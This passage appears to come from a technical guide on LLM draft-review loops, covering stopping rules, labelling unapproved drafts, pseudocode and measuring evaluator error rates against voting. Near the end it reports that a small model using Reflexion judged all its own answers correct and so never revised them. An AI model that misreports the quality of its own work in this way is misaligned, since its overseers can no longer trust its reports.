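When a harness reaches its limit, it can return the best draft with the remaining objections, ask a person to decide, or report failure. The objections must come from the review of the draft it returns. If the third of five drafts is best, the review of the fifth may describe faults that the third doesn't have.

The harness can return an unapproved draft if someone will read it before using it, as with a report or a translation. If a mistake would be serious and someone is available to review the draft, that person should decide what to do with it. If another program will act on the result without checking it, for example by installing the code, the harness should report failure. It should always label the draft as unapproved, so that nobody assumes the loop ended because the draft passed.

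Claude Code's /goal command handles several of these endings differently, as Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains. If the evaluator considers the goal impossible, the program records it as failed, with the reason. If the agent keeps replying to the evaluator but uses no tools for several turns, the program stops, prints a warning and returns control to the user. An error the user must fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal and produces a different message. A temporary error leaves the goal active.

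The Agent SDK also returns separate results for success, hitting the turn limit, hitting the budget limit and execution errors, but only a successful result includes the final text. A developer who wants the best draft when a run hits a limit must therefore save drafts while the loop runs.

The basic loop from Anthropic's sample code needs these changes:

```
draft = generator(instructions, criteria, task)
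history = []
repeat:
    review = evaluator(criteria, task, draft)
    if review is missing or unreadable:
        review = evaluator(criteria, task, draft)     (one retry)
    if review is still missing or unreadable:
        add (draft, "not reviewed") to history
        outcome = "evaluator error"
        leave the loop
    add (draft, review) to history
    if verdict is PASS:        return "approved", draft
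    if verdict is IMPOSSIBLE:  return "failed", reason
    if the round limit is reached,
       or another round would exceed the budget,
       or the last two revisions changed almost nothing:
        outcome = the condition that was met
        leave the loop
    draft = generator(instructions, criteria, task, history)

best = selector(criteria, task, history)
return outcome, best, open objections to best
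```

The generator now gets the criteria from the start, and each old draft stays with its feedback. The harness checks the limits after an evaluation, so it never returns a revision without first attempting to evaluate it. The selector should use test results where they exist and direct comparisons otherwise, and the budget has to leave enough money to run it. If the task has tests, the harness should also run them before calling the evaluator.

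### Measuring a loop before using it

Anthropic recommends trying a large job on a small slice of the work first. A developer can use that trial to measure the loop:

1. Collect typical tasks, and have someone who knows the work mark the first drafts as acceptable or not without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.
2. Run the evaluator on those drafts, and count false rejections, false acceptances and errors separately.
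3. Switch off the early exits, run every task to the limit, and save all drafts, reviews and costs.
4. Mark the revised drafts, and calculate the harm and recovery rates.
5. Apply each stopping rule to the saved drafts, as Shrivastava did, and check how often the selector picks the draft that a person considers best.
6. Compare the result with a single call, with fresh attempts at the same cost, and with a single call to a stronger model.

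In the finished loop, the generator revises only rejected drafts, so the harm and recovery rates among those drafts matter most. Suppose a trial of one round on 100 tasks gives these counts:

| First drafts | Number | Rejected | Correct after revision of the rejected drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong | 40 | 32 | 12 |

The false-rejection rate is 10% and the false-acceptance rate is 20%. The loop finishes with 71 correct answers, including the 54 correct drafts that the evaluator accepted, compared with 60 from a single call. If the harness instead discarded the 38 rejected drafts and asked for fresh ones, of which 15 were correct, it would finish with 69 correct answers without any criticism. The evaluator's verdicts and a second attempt therefore account for nine of the 11 answers gained, and the criticism accounts for at most two, which could be chance.

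A sample of this size gives only rough estimates. The actual false-rejection rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%, and the false-acceptance rate from 10% to 35%. That is enough to identify an evaluator that rejects nearly everything, but not to choose between two good ones.

For questions with short answers, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives a low-compute way to compare the loop with voting at equal token counts. The developer generates 16 independent answers to each question once, then repeatedly draws smaller groups from them and takes the most common answer in each. This shows how accurate voting is with any number of answers up to 16. The loop is worth using only if it is more accurate than a vote that uses the same number of tokens, counting the tokens in critiques.

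Mirzaei compared seven methods against voting, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on math. Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Even at 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting. Mirzaei counted only the tokens the models wrote, so including the tokens they reread from earlier drafts would probably have made these methods look worse.

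Results for larger reasoning models conflict. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting over independent attempts beat repeated revision on 30 AIME problems. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that revision did better at equal compute. Both tested Qwen3 models, so a developer can't choose between the methods based on the model's name alone.

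Making several fresh attempts also requires a good way to choose between them. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), models translated questions into database queries. With GPT-4o, generating three queries and keeping the first that returned any result scored 0.467, below the 0.527 for a single attempt. Correction with feedback from the database scored 0.542 at a similar cost. A fair comparison would have let the sampling method use the same checks as the correction loop.

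The developer should also record how often the loop revises an answer. In Mirzaei's tests, the smallest model running ordinary Reflexion judged all its answers correct, so it never retried. Its scores, which looked good for the cost, were therefore those of a single call.
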